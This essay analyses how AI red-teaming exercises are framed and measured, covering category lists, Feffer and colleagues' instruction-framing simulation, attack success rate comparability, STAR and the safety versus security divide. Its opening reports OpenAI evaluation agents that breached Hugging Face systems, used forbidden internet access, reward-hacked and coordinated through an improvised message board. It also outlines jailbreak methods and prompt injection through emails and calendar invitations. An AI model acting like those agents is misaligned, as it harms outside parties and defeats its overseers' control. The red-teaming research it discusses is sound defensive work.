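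OpenAI had considered that an agent might misuse a network. Its technical report lists the risks its controls were meant to address, which were unauthorised outgoing traffic, connections to prohibited destinations, and too little visibility into what a model did on the network. The company expected an isolated environment to contain the agents and intended them to work separately in most tests. It left off many of its product safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and the monitors that check models' written reasoning weren't running on these evaluations. These choices suggest that OpenAI expected a dangerous ability to cause harm mainly through customer misuse after release, not during testing.

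The harm didn't require anyone to be malicious. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face told law enforcement about an attack by an autonomous agent before it knew whose agent it was. Hugging Face's chief executive later said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

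Others had already identified much of this. ETSI's ontology, published the year before, includes AI threat agents. OpenAI calls the agents' main motive reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend, and describes it as a long-standing problem that it has studied extensively. OpenAI seems to have missed the combination of its own model as the actor, an outside company as the victim, and an evaluation as the occasion. A team could have found that gap by querying an ontology, but only if it had entered the model under test as a possible actor. Microsoft's ontology would have made this awkward, because it defines the actor as the person or people the testers are imitating.

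The agents' cooperation is harder to explain by an incomplete list. Agents with separate tasks left each other messages on a shared service, and some stopped their own work to help the group. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a collective of agents acting offensively without authorisation. It also warns that agents can combine weaknesses into a route that people might miss if they assess each weakness separately. A list could have included unauthorised communication between agents, but that entry is much easier to think of now that it has happened.

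Exploring wouldn't necessarily have prevented the breach, since OpenAI's staff saw some of this behaviour weeks earlier. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using the improvised message board and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but those on call advised that there was no need to stop it. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know how significant the messages were. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Staff had seen the failure, but OpenAI lacked a clear enough rule for deciding whether it was serious and who should stop the test.

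On balance, the incident suggests that a list could have included this type of actor, which was already known, and that OpenAI left it out of its plans. But the list looks easier to write in hindsight than it was. Most of the detail also comes from OpenAI's account of its own failure, although the company brought in outside advisers to check its main findings.

OpenAI has since built an evaluation that measures how readily a model compromises infrastructure while taking ExploitGym. OpenAI found that this tendency could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI has turned an unexpected failure into something it can measure, much as Microsoft's red team recommends. It acknowledges that future incidents may not resemble this one, so a good result on the new evaluation wouldn't rule out a different unexpected failure.

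### Categories that explorers don't state

A tester who starts without a list still has ideas about what would be worth finding. One person Inie and colleagues interviewed defined red teaming as getting a model to do something its creators didn't want. This definition makes the developer's intentions the standard, even if nobody has written them down. The games had a similar effect, because people trying to get a model to give a drug recipe are all looking for much the same failure.

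The harms that participants raised most often were misinformation, automated hacking and the ease of breaking into systems that rely on ordinary language. Several doubted that offensive output was among the most serious harms, and one said that nobody should care if an AI says racist things. A group with these priorities could explore for weeks and find little stereotyping because few of them were looking for it.

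People who write lists also have priorities, but readers can inspect a list and see what is missing. Explorers could provide some of that openness by writing down what they expect to find before they start and noting which leads they dropped. Casper and colleagues' method requires part of this, because a team must choose its labels before it attacks. Recruiting testers who disagree about what matters would also help. A vague instruction doesn't remove the problem, because its wording can still influence what testers look for. Experiments comparing broad and narrow instructions have measured this influence.

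### Results that are hard to compare or certify

Exploratory work often leaves poor records. Most of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed had no organised way of keeping their prompts or the model's replies, though many thought they should. Prompts also stop working when developers update their models, so a second team may be unable to repeat an attack even with the exact wording. Exploration also has no obvious stopping point. If explorers find three problems in one chatbot and ten in another, a customer can't tell whether the first is safer or its testers stopped sooner.

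Derczynski and colleagues accept this and say it would be pointless to treat garak's results as a benchmark, because each team adapts the scan to its own setting. garak can also group the same results by OWASP's top ten, Risk Cards or other schemes, and the choice of scheme affects which categories appear to have the most failures. This variation is acceptable when one organisation is deciding how to use one model, but it doesn't help a regulator or buyer who has to compare two products.

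Casper and colleagues offer a partial solution, since their method produces labelled examples, a classifier and a prompt writer that others can reuse. A second team could apply the same definition to another model and compare the results. But it would inherit the disagreements among the first team's labellers. The two people who labelled each statement in the GPT-3 experiment agreed only 60.5% of the time, and in 11.7% of cases one said true and the other false. The method is also labour-intensive, because people have to read and label thousands of outputs before the attack begins.

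An outside body could certify a model's result on a repeatable test like this. It could also confirm how long a team explored, who the testers were and what access they had. But it couldn't certify that the team had found every problem. A completed checklist can't show that either, although it may seem to.

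## How far the framing decides what is found

A team's categories determine what it reports. People who prefer to explore before setting categories suspect that the categories also affect what testers try and what they notice, but this is harder to establish. If they are right, a report that lists no problems may reflect the testers' instructions as much as the system.

The most direct evidence comes from a simulation in which AI models did the testing, and the evidence about human testers is weaker.

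### How instructions differ

For their 2026 study of framing, Feffer and colleagues first reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 with human testers and 190 automated. They found that the instructions varied in 13 ways. Four concern the text: how narrowly it names a type of harm, how long it is, whether it gives examples, and whether it defines harm. The rest concern the conditions of the exercise, such as the testers' expertise, the systems they can reach, time limits and pay.

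Some red-teaming instructions are a single sentence and others exceed 500 words, and testers may have half an hour or two weeks. Organisers often tell people what they mustn't do, such as delete data, but commonly tell models that no legal or ethical limits apply. Two teams could therefore test the same system for the same harm with very different instructions.

The review covers only what organisations made public. Some withhold their instructions to prevent misuse, and published reports may leave out what organisers told testers in person.

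### A simulation with 45 sets of instructions

To isolate the effect of the wording, Feffer and colleagues took five real sets of instructions written for human testers. The instructions came from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the AI security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). A language model rewrote each set to target autonomy harm, physical harm or psychological harm, three domains from the taxonomy by Abercrombie and colleagues.

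The model did this at three levels of specificity. For physical harm, the low level named only the domain, the medium level named loss of life, and the high level added the example of instructions for making ricin, a poison. Combining five templates, three domains and three levels gave 45 sets of instructions.

The same model, GLM-4.7-Flash, then read each set and wrote 100 attack prompts. The prompts didn't work unrefined, so the researchers refined them with PAIR, in which the attacking model revises a prompt after seeing the target's reply. They made 22,500 attacks on five models with public weights. Some of the models failed to respond properly, which left 20,812 valid items. Gemini 3.8 Flash rated each reply from 1 to 10, and the researchers counted a score of 6 or more as a success.

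These are the success rates by domain and level of specificity:

| Harm named | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All three | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

The overall rate in the bottom row recovers at the high level only because of psychological harm. In the other two domains, the rate fell at each step, so a team testing for physical harm would be wrong to conclude from the overall figures that it should be either vague or very specific.

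The pattern also depends on the target model. On GLM-5.2, the success rate for physical harm fell from 13.9% at low specificity to 5.1% at medium and 5.3% at high. Feffer and colleagues think that naming a severe harm triggered the model's refusals. But on Mistral Small, the rate rose with specificity, from 11.5% to 15.7%.

Moving up a level of precision can also change the subject. Autonomy harm means losing the ability to make one's own decisions or control one's own work. At the medium level it becomes copyright and other intellectual property loss, and at the high level the example is a long passage from the novel *Snow Crash*. A model may be better at refusing to reproduce a novel than at respecting its user's choices, so the lower rate doesn't show that precise wording made the attacks worse.

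### Examples and definitions

Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. The rate was 15.1% with definitions of harm and 18.7% without them. Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker something to imitate, while a definition may provoke refusals. Short instructions had a success rate of 18.0%, medium ones 14.9% and long ones 19.2%.

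These results are less secure than those for domain and specificity, because the researchers didn't assign examples or definitions at random; each template either had them or didn't. Only the Anthropic and UK AISI templates included examples, so the comparison for examples is between those two templates and the other three. Those two were also the longest.

One of the three templates without examples was Gray Swan's, written for professionals who test computer security. When the model rewrote it for physical harm, the attacker asked a chatbot to check whether a roof hatch would open without a key. Prompts like that could easily lower the success rate for templates without examples, whether or not examples help.

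The comparison for definitions, which sets the Meta and UK AISI templates against the other three, has the same weakness. This evidence doesn't justify deleting a team's definitions of harm, particularly since people need those definitions in order to agree on what they have found.

### How large the effects are

Feffer and colleagues conclude that the choice of risk domain matters nearly as much as the choice of target model. They estimate that a typical change of domain (one standard deviation) multiplies the odds of success by about 1.24, and a typical change of target model by about 1.31.

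Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a multiplier of 1.24 doesn't mean that the success rate rises by 24%. At a base rate of 17%, which is close to the overall rate in the study, the odds are 0.17 ÷ 0.83, or about 0.205. The two changes then work out as follows:

Domain: 0.205 × 1.24 ≈ 0.254, and 0.254 ÷ 1.254 ≈ 20%

Target model: 0.205 × 1.31 ≈ 0.268, and 0.268 ÷ 1.268 ≈ 21%

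A typical change of domain moves the success rate from 17% to about 20%, and a typical change of model moves it to about 21%. These effects are modest, and the estimates are imprecise because they come from only three domains and five models.

The near-tie depends heavily on which models the researchers attacked. When they added a proprietary frontier model that was much harder to attack than the other five, the standard deviation between targets rose from 0.273 to 1.742 on their logarithmic scale, which raises the multiplier from 1.31 to about 5.7. From the same 17% base, that would take the success rate up to about 54% or down to about 3%. For a buyer choosing between a well-defended and a poorly defended model, the choice of model would probably matter far more than the domain named in the instructions.

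Including the sixth model did not change the direction of the instructions' effects, which supports the idea that wording matters. Length was the strongest predictor overall, but for the frontier model alone it had no significant effect.

The researchers also tried a frontier model as the attacker. Success rates rose, and specificity and length still mattered. Examples and definitions became statistically significant only after the researchers removed their adjustment for other differences between the templates. They removed it because five templates are too few to separate these effects. For the same reason, the result can't show whether the examples or something else about the templates made the difference.

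### Is coverage "a design decision"?

Feffer and colleagues describe risk coverage as "a design decision rather than a discovery". In one sense this hardly needs an experiment, since, as they point out, an exercise can't certify that a harm is absent if nobody was asked to look for it.

A stronger reading is that the framing determines which failures a team finds. The simulation gives this limited support because it measured how often attacks succeeded, not how many different failures they exposed. An attacker that gets the same bad answer from 20 prompts scores higher than one that finds 10 separate problems.

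The simulation also wasn't set up to detect failures that nobody had asked for. The judge was told to rate whether a reply violated ethical, legal or safety guidelines and answered the task. If a model refused to explain how to make a weapon but insulted the user's religion, the judge would probably have given the reply a low score. A team that feared its list was too narrow would most want to know about unexpected failures like this.

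The attacks also weren't always about the named harm. In the published samples, instructions on autonomy led to a request to explain climate change, and instructions on copyright led to requests for a coffee shop logo and for the process of making LSD. If a model had explained how to make LSD, the judge might well have recorded it as a successful copyright attack. This attacker evidently didn't stay within its framing very well, though a more capable one might.

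There is better evidence that the framing changes what the attacks are about, but it comes from examples the researchers selected. In one pair, both sets of instructions asked for self-harm content. The attacker cast the target as a forum moderator with a tool for finding distressed users when it used Gray Swan's template, and as a therapist with a client in crisis when it used Anthropic's. The moderator prompt might expose a privacy failure, and the therapist prompt dangerous advice. A systematic count of such differences would have tested the claim about coverage more directly than success rates can.

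The testers were also models. Human testers might stray further from their instructions, because they get curious or bored and bring their own experience of what can go wrong. Or they might follow the instructions more closely if their pay depended on it. Feffer and colleagues accept that simulations can't replace research with human testers, and that a different judge could have produced quite different rates.

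Their main practical advice doesn't depend on the stronger reading. They want teams to publish their instructions, or at least describe them along the 13 dimensions, because readers can't interpret a success rate without this information. They also note that rewriting instructions takes almost no effort compared with building a stronger attacker. A team could therefore run the same exercise under two or three framings and see whether its conclusions change.

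### When two success rates can be compared

Even if two teams publish their instructions, their success rates may not be comparable. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful. The rates must estimate quantities that make sense to compare (conceptual coherence), and each rate must measure its quantity accurately (measurement validity).

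To meet the first condition, a team has to specify what counts as success, which goals an attacker might have, and under what conditions the attacker works. Suppose two chatbots each answer the same 100 legal questions, with these results:

| | Replies with no disclaimer | Replies with a false legal claim |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot X | 30 | 10 |
| Chatbot Y | 5 | 20 |

Two teams can both count failures correctly and still report rates that aren't comparable, because they define failure differently. For example, one team tests X, counts missing disclaimers as failures and reports a rate of 30%. Another tests Y, counts false claims and reports 20%. A buyer who compared the two rates would choose Y, although it misleads users twice as often as X.

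Two teams can also define a harmful reply the same way but allow different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a published comparison of two jailbreaking methods, in which Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89% of requests and GCG on 31%. The researchers judged a single reply to each request for GCG, but for Generation Exploitation they generated 392 replies to each request and judged the most promising one.

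That matters a great deal, because a model that complies with a request only 1% of the time will very probably do so at least once in 392 attempts:

1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98

Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a medical trial that measures survival after two years for one treatment and after three years for the other. They also tested how much repetition alone could achieve. Without any jailbreak, they sent each of 160 requests to Llama 2, an older model, 50 times, at a setting that made its replies highly random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. An earlier study, which used a different judge, had reported an 88% success rate for its best jailbreak on the same model.

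The second condition fails if the judge makes different mistakes on different systems. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. The rate that the team can expect to report is:

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In an example from the paper, two systems are equally vulnerable, but errors by the judge make one look considerably safer. Attacks succeed half the time on both systems, and the judge labels about 80% of the replies from each correctly, yet the team reports attack success rates of 46% for the first and 60% for the second. These figures would result if the judge detected 76% of real successes and wrongly flagged 16% of failed attacks on the first system, but detected 90% and wrongly flagged 30% on the second.

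Researchers found that two of their judges often mistook a safe kind of reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want teams to report a judge's accuracy separately for each target system and attack method.

The prompts can be invalid too. One widely used set of "harmful" requests, all meant to violate AI companies' usage policies, includes a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. When Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten of its requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy, they found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two that were plainly allowed. If a model answered all ten, the attack success rate would be 100%, which most readers would take as a sign of danger.

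A precise definition isn't enough to solve these problems. As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, a team could define a failure as any reply containing the word "hibiscus" and measure it accurately, but nobody could tell from the result whether the system was safe.

Their argument also applies to the framing study. The sample attacks for physical harm included a question about breaking into a house at night at the low level of specificity, and requests about car bombs and nerve gas at the high level. The success rates of 14.6% and 12.5% are therefore for attacks with different goals, and the lower rate may well be more worrying. Feffer and colleagues know about this problem and treat the rates as a rough guide to where results differ.

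Small tests add further uncertainty. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), which emphasizes rare failures, Chouldechova and her co-authors showed that tests rarely meet the conditions for a valid comparison. If a system fails in 3% of attempts, a team that makes 100 independent attempts has about a 5% chance of seeing no failures. Two teams could therefore test the same system under the same framing and report different results by chance.

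None of this applies to a team that only wants to show that a failure is possible, and Chouldechova and colleagues explicitly exempt such work. If a tester gets the email assistant to send out a planted file, the company has a problem whatever the attack's success rate.

### Can instructions steer human testers?

The best evidence about human testers comes from *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), which recruited 225 people to hold 8,360 conversations with a proprietary model. Software wrote their instructions by filling in a template with random values. The instructions specified which rule to make the model break, how aggressively to attack and what sort of use to imitate, such as a search for information. If the rule was about hate speech or stereotypes, they also named a demographic group. Testers chose their own topics.

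Weidinger and colleagues compared these conversations with data from DEF CON, data from an earlier exercise at Anthropic, and conversations that ordinary users had flagged because a model did something undesirable. They took up to 4,000 conversations from each source and used software to sort them into 20 clusters by content. The table gives the share of each source's conversations in five of these clusters, calculated from the published counts.

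| Cluster | STAR | Anthropic | DEF CON | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and race bias, women | 25.5% | 3.7% | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Requests for help with malicious acts | 1.0% | 21.2% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Personal and financial data, celebrities | 0.2% | 3.2% | 12.7% | 0.8% |
| Maths | 0.0% | 0.2% | 9.2% | 2.2% |
| Advice and recommendations | 1.3% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 30.1% |

STAR's testers concentrated on the harms their instructions named, so the steering seems to have worked. Weidinger and colleagues also suggest that open-ended instructions don't give broader coverage. They argue that testers at Anthropic and DEF CON had more freedom but still clustered in areas that the organisers hadn't described as main targets.

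This part of the argument is doubtful because those exercises were less open than it implies. The DEF CON organisers had set challenges about false maths answers and hidden credit card numbers, and two of the clusters match them closely. Anthropic's instructions, which Feffer and colleagues reprint, told people to make the AI "behave badly" but also listed example topics, such as asking for help with something illegal like robbing a bank. The large cluster of malicious requests may show testers following that example more than choosing their own topics.

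If so, the comparison is better evidence that framing affects what is found than that detailed instructions work better. It isn't conclusive for either, because the exercises also used different testers and attacked different models. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on existing datasets instead of varying the instructions experimentally.

The bottom row of the table is the most troubling for red teams in general. Almost a third of the conversations that users flagged were about advice and recommendations, compared with less than 1% of those from the three exercises combined. Users may flag a reply just because it is unhelpful, so many of these conversations may have involved no serious harm. The clusters could also partly reflect differences in writing style. Still, testers in all three exercises paid little attention to a kind of use that often disappointed real people.

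STAR also produced a finding that depended on how its designers had divided the categories. The model was not significantly more likely to produce hate speech or stereotypes about one race or gender than another. But the instructions also named combinations of race and gender, and tests of these combinations showed that the model treated some groups of non-white women worse than the separate results would predict. A team that tested race and gender only separately could have honestly reported finding no significant difference.

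Weidinger and colleagues warn, however, that specialists may find it harder to use their expertise if they have to follow a template closely. They suggest giving specialists the generated instructions as a starting point. They also limited the instructions to five settings because testers can only keep so much in mind.

### Tools with a threat model built in

Software can restrict testers even if their instructions don't. CSET reviewed 23 red-teaming resources and argues that each tool has a built-in threat model, because its designers have already decided what kinds of data it handles, how much it automates and who can operate it.

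Suppose a company worries that its email assistant might damage the company's systems without anyone attacking it. CSET points out that a tool for tricking an assistant into leaking data wouldn't properly test for this, because the people involved, the harm and its consequences are different. The company could run thousands of tests with that tool and learn very little about the risk it was worried about.

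The tools vary in how much a team can change them. Benchmark-style tools run a ready-made set of prompts, which is convenient but fixes the threat model. Evaluation harnesses, such as UK AISI's Inspect, let a team supply its own data and tests. But customising a harness takes programming skill, so a team of psychologists or community members might have to accept the developers' threat model, even when they are the people best able to recognise a harm.

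Tools can also affect which results count as failures. More than half of the 18 evaluation tools used AI models as judges. CSET found none with explicit infrastructure for human scoring, and it found no discussion in their documentation of how reliable the AI judges were. Some tools give only summary figures, which makes it hard for a team to check whether a judge missed something.

A tool's threat model isn't always obvious. CSET classes garak as a benchmark-style tool centred on prompt injection, although garak also tests for other problems, such as toxic text. A team would do better to read a tool's list of tests than to rely on how others classify it.

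The review identifies plausible ways for a tool to narrow an exercise, but it doesn't measure how much they matter. To do that, someone would have to give similar teams different tools and compare what they found.

### An experiment that would settle more of this

The same design would work for category lists, and it would need human teams. An organiser could plant 12 failures in a product such as the email assistant. For example, the assistant might follow instructions hidden in calendar invitations, invent court rulings, or give women more cautious career advice than men. The organiser would write two lists of categories, each covering a different half of the failures, and randomly assign each team one of the lists or none. All the teams would have the same access and number of hours, and they could report anything they considered a problem.

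Each failure would be on one list and missing from the other, so the organiser could compare how often teams found it when it was listed and when it wasn't. Suppose 70% of the teams with invented rulings on their list found them, and only 30% of the other teams did. The failure was the same for both groups, so the difference couldn't be due to how hard it was to find.

The teams without a list would show whether having one makes teams miss problems. If half of them found the invented rulings, a list helps teams find what it names but makes them more likely to miss what it leaves out. If only 30% did, a list still helps with what it names, and it doesn't make teams more likely to miss this failure.

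The organiser would have thought of all the planted failures, so the experiment should also count failures that weren't planted. Assessors who didn't know which list, if any, a team had used would collect these from every team's reports, apply one standard to all of them and remove duplicates. If the teams without a list found more of them, the case for exploring first would be much stronger.

The results would depend more on the number of teams than on the number of prompts, because prompts from one team aren't independent evidence about its list. By a standard calculation, the organiser would need about 40 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 70% and 40% on a single failure. Fewer might be enough if the analysis combined all 12 failures. This would be expensive for a single company, but thousands of people signed up for the competition at DEF CON,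 and its organisers could have given participants different lists at little extra cost.

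## Whether security vulnerabilities and responsible-AI harms fit one scheme

Microsoft's AI red team records security vulnerabilities and responsible-AI harms in the same ontology. Many other organisations handle them separately, with different testers, reporting forms and severity scores. Two cases from *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* show why people doubt that one scheme can cover both.

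In one case, the team tested an application that uses generative AI to process videos. The application relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video tool, which left it open to server-side request forgery. In this attack, an attacker gets a server to send requests that the attacker couldn't send directly. The testers scanned the application's services, uploaded a specially written video file and watched for replies containing details of internal resources.

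In the other case, the team tested an image generator for gender bias. They wrote prompts that didn't specify anyone's gender, such as one about a secretary talking to a boss. They ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the images by hand.

The table compares the two failures. Its entries on severity, reporting and repairing the bias come from general practice rather than from the case studies.

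| | Server flaw | Gender bias |
|---|---|---|
| Does it need an attacker? | Yes, someone has to upload a malicious file | No, an ordinary prompt is enough |
| Who needs protecting? | The company, and anyone whose data is on its servers | People whom the images stereotype, including those who never use the product |
| Can others reproduce it? | Usually, with the same file | Only as a rate over many images |
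| What causes it? | An outdated component with a known kind of flaw | "Model bias", which mostly restates the problem |
| How severe is it? | It depends on the access an attacker gains | It depends on how people use the images, and on who is judging |
| How can the developer repair it? | Update the component and isolate it from the network | Perhaps retrain the model or restrict its use |
| Where can an outsider report it? | To the vendor, through an established process | Often unclear |

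Many failures are harder to classify than these two cases. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes the traditional division, in which safety work protects the world from the system and security work protects the system from malicious people. But some users provoke a chatbot out of curiosity or for fun, and it is hard to say whether they are attackers. A single failure can also involve both kinds of work, as when an attacker disables a safeguard and the system then injures somebody.

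Deciding who needs protecting can be just as hard. Critics of jailbreak research say that the bomb-making instructions extracted from chatbots are too naive to be dangerous. Qi and colleagues reply that, from a security perspective, a broken safeguard is a failure however poor the instructions are. They think studying such failures now will help developers protect more capable models later. This is reasonable, but it treats the safeguard as an asset in itself, and a team that thinks only this way could spend weeks defending a refusal that protects nobody.

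### What Microsoft's testers often don't know

Microsoft's red team says that responsible-AI harms are harder to assess than traditional security vulnerabilities, which are usually reproducible, explainable and fairly easy to rate for severity. When a tester finds a prompt that produces a harmful reply, the team often doesn't know how likely that prompt, or one like it, is to do so again. It also has little insight into why the prompt worked, so it can't easily predict which others will. And people may disagree about whether the reply is harmful, so the team needs a detailed policy to judge it.

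All three problems affect the image generator. Suppose 40 of the 50 images had shown the secretary as a woman (the paper doesn't give the real count). By a standard calculation, the rate over a very large number of images could plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 89%. The testers still wouldn't know what in the training had produced that rate, or whether "nurse" and "surgeon" would give a similar one. They would also have to decide what rate is acceptable. Some people would want half the secretaries to be women, while others would want the images to match the actual workforce, in which most secretaries are women.

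A single bad output may not be worth reporting, because everyone expects models to make some mistakes. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) gives the example of a spam filter. Telling the vendor that it missed one email is of little use, and even thousands of missed emails may lead only to a small update of the training data. A reliable method for getting past the filter is much more valuable. But developers consider some outputs unacceptable even once. Somebody has to decide case by case where a failure falls between an expected mistake and an unacceptable one.

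However, Microsoft compares responsible-AI harms with *traditional* vulnerabilities, and attacks on AI models share two of the three problems. If a stranger's email contains hidden instructions for a company's AI assistant to send them a file, the attack may work on some attempts and fail on others, and nobody can fully explain why. Only the third problem, disagreement about harm, doesn't arise, because the company can easily tell whether the stranger received the file. Reproducibility and clarity of cause therefore differ more between ordinary software and AI models than between security and responsible AI.

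Likelihood also matters in different ways to the two kinds of tester. Qi and colleagues explain that people who work on accidents usually try to reduce the average loss, while security researchers try to reduce the worst loss an adversary can cause. If L(x) is the loss from an input x, the two aims are:

Accidents: minimise the average of L(x) over ordinary inputs

Attacks: minimise the maximum of L(x) over every input an attacker can send

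Suppose ordinary users trigger a failure once in a million conversations. Ten million conversations would then produce about ten accidents, on average. An attacker who knew what triggered the failure could cause it every time. The same weakness could therefore be both a tolerable accident risk and a serious vulnerability, and a report that gave only the rate in ordinary use or only the rate under attack would mislead readers concerned with the other risk.

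### When the user means no harm

Microsoft's red team thinks it is "probably worse" for a chatbot to produce harmful content for an ordinary user than to produce the same content for an attacker. It observes that most AI safety research assumes hostile intent and overlooks the ways systems fail by accident.

The paper doesn't argue for this ranking at length, but there are often good reasons for it. Interviews by Inie and colleagues suggested that an insult matters less to someone who worked hard to provoke it. If one harmless sentence causes the failure, many other users will probably run into it too.

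The ranking doesn't hold for every harm. If a model gives someone a working method for making a nerve agent, the danger depends heavily on whether they want to use it. A student who received the method by accident would probably ignore it. The word "probably" in Microsoft's claim is therefore important. A red team would do better to rank the two cases separately for each harm.

In Microsoft's ontology, the actor can be a scammer or a typical chatbot user. Microsoft's record of the tests in which testers posed as users in distress lists the actor as a "distressed user" and the impact as possible damage to the user's mental health. Oddly, it also lists the technique "LLM Roleplaying" and the tactic "Defense Evasion", which in MITRE's catalogues covers the ways an attacker avoids detection.

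A grieving person who confides in a chatbot isn't evading any defences. The role-playing seems to be the testers' own, since they were pretending to be in distress and a real user wouldn't be. A search of Microsoft's records for evasion attacks would return this conversation along with the jailbreaks.

Developers often respond to a jailbreak by making the model refuse more requests. That could be the wrong fix when someone tells a chatbot that they are thinking of suicide, because an abrupt refusal could itself do harm. The developer needs to teach the model how to respond well, which is a different task from stopping people who want to get past its restrictions.

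The record of the gender bias test has no evasion tactic. It lists only "ML Model Access", which here means little more than typing a prompt. So the ontology doesn't require testers to describe every failure as an attack, and someone could correct the distressed user's record by deleting one entry.

On this evidence, Microsoft's ontology unites security vulnerabilities and responsible-AI harms through the actor, the weakness and the impact, all of which make sense with or without an attacker. The tactics and techniques fit failures without an attacker less well, because Microsoft takes them from catalogues of attacks. The red team records both kinds of failure in the same form but relies on different authorities for what counts as a failure. It takes many of its security impacts from MITRE's catalogues, and it works with Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI to define categories such as hate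 speech and self-harm.

### A worked example: the benefits office

An invented example shows what can go wrong when two teams use separate definitions. A government benefits office wants to launch a chatbot that can look up claimants' records and explain the rules. Before launch, testers hold 1,000 conversations with it, half as attackers and half as ordinary claimants. Each conversation contains at most one failure.

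| Failure | Attackers | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot leaks personal data | 15 | 5 |
| The chatbot gives wrong advice about benefits | 0 | 30 |
| The chatbot produces abuse | 10 | 0 |

Suppose there are 60 failures in total. The security team counts only failures in which an attacker breaches confidentiality, and reports 15. The responsible-AI team works from a list that includes wrong advice and abuse but leaves out privacy because it assumes the security team handles it, and reports 40. A manager who adds the two reports gets 55, so five failures go unreported.

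Both teams have missed the five accidental leaks. In one, a claimant asks when her next payment is due, and the chatbot answers with another woman's name and address. Each team has applied its own definition correctly. The security team ignores the leak because nobody attacked the chatbot, and the responsible-AI team ignores it because privacy isn't on its list.

Five leaks may not sound like many, but half of the test conversations came from attackers, which is very unlikely in real use. Suppose the chatbot has 100,000 conversations in a month and attackers account for 1% of them. At the rates found in the test, the leaks would be:

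To attackers: 1,000 × 15/500 = 30

To ordinary users: 99,000 × 5/500 = 990

The kind of leak that neither team reported would be 33 times as common as the kind the security team reported. It wouldn't necessarily be 33 times as bad, because an attacker can choose a victim, and might be a violent man looking for his former wife's new address. But the office would want to know about 990 leaks a month before it launched the chatbot.

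The teams could find these leaks without adopting a common scheme. If the security team counted leaks to anyone, it would report 20 failures, and if the responsible-AI team added privacy to its list, it would report all 60. But if both teams made these changes, both would report the same 20 leaks, and the manager would get a total of 80. A shared record would prevent this double counting. Even a simple table like the one above, drawn up before the tests, would show any combination of user and failure that nobody had agreed to cover.

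### The case for joining them

Qi and colleagues argue that anyone managing the risks of AI should explicitly consider both safety and security. Much of their paper is about how the two fields differ, and they don't want to merge the definitions. They worry that if people use "AI safety" loosely, each group may assume the term covers something it doesn't. For example, academics might call for AI safety rules that they expect to include security, while the officials who write the rules leave it out.

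Qi and colleagues take the regulation of medical devices in the US as evidence that a general duty to manage risk doesn't guarantee attention to attackers. Device makers already had to manage safety risks, but in 2014 the Food and Drug Administration issued guidance to ensure that they also considered cybersecurity. Congress passed legislation on the matter in 2022.

They also searched the technical report on Llama 2, a language model that Meta released in 2023, and found the word "safety" 299 times and "security" five times. None of the five mentions was about the security of AI models, which suggests that the subject had been neglected. Counting words is a crude test, though, since a report can discuss attacks without using the word "security".

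A more practical reason for joining the two is that safeguards against harm can fail under attack. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, which works reasonably well when people simply ask, but a determined criminal will try something else if the model refuses. Qi and colleagues say that early red teams rarely used the attacks that security researchers would have considered, and want red teams to state which kind of user they are testing against.

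*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) also treats safety and security as distinct disciplines but calls for a single framework to manage both. It recommends that red teams look for both kinds of failure and include security specialists, ethicists, lawyers and social scientists. In the benefits office, such a team might well have noticed the accidental leaks, because the security specialist would recognise a data leak and the social scientist would ask what happens to ordinary claimants. This example is plausible, but it doesn't show that mixed teams find more problems.

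Joint management can't remove conflicts between the two aims. Qi and colleagues cite research in which training a model to resist adversarial inputs made it less accurate on ordinary ones. Similarly, the benefits office might be able to stop most leaks by blocking every question that mentions a payment, but then many claimants couldn't find out when their money was coming. If the same people are responsible for both kinds of failure, they are more likely to notice the conflict before the office installs the block.

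### The case for keeping them apart

NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming* divides LLM red teaming into two areas. Security red teaming tests whether attacks can violate properties such as confidentiality, integrity and availability. Content-based red teaming tests whether someone can manipulate a model into breaking a "behavior contract", meaning a stated or implied standard for its outputs. Breaches include bigoted replies, instructions for crimes, and promises made on the model owner's behalf.

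The main reason for the division is expertise. NVIDIA says that testers usually need a security background to use security findings and judge their impact, while content findings usually call for an ethics team, lawyers or other specialists. A security engineer can work out how far an intruder could get with a stolen login, but has no special ability to judge whether advice to a grieving person was harmful. NVIDIA also wants people to state which kind of red teaming they mean, because audiences make different assumptions.

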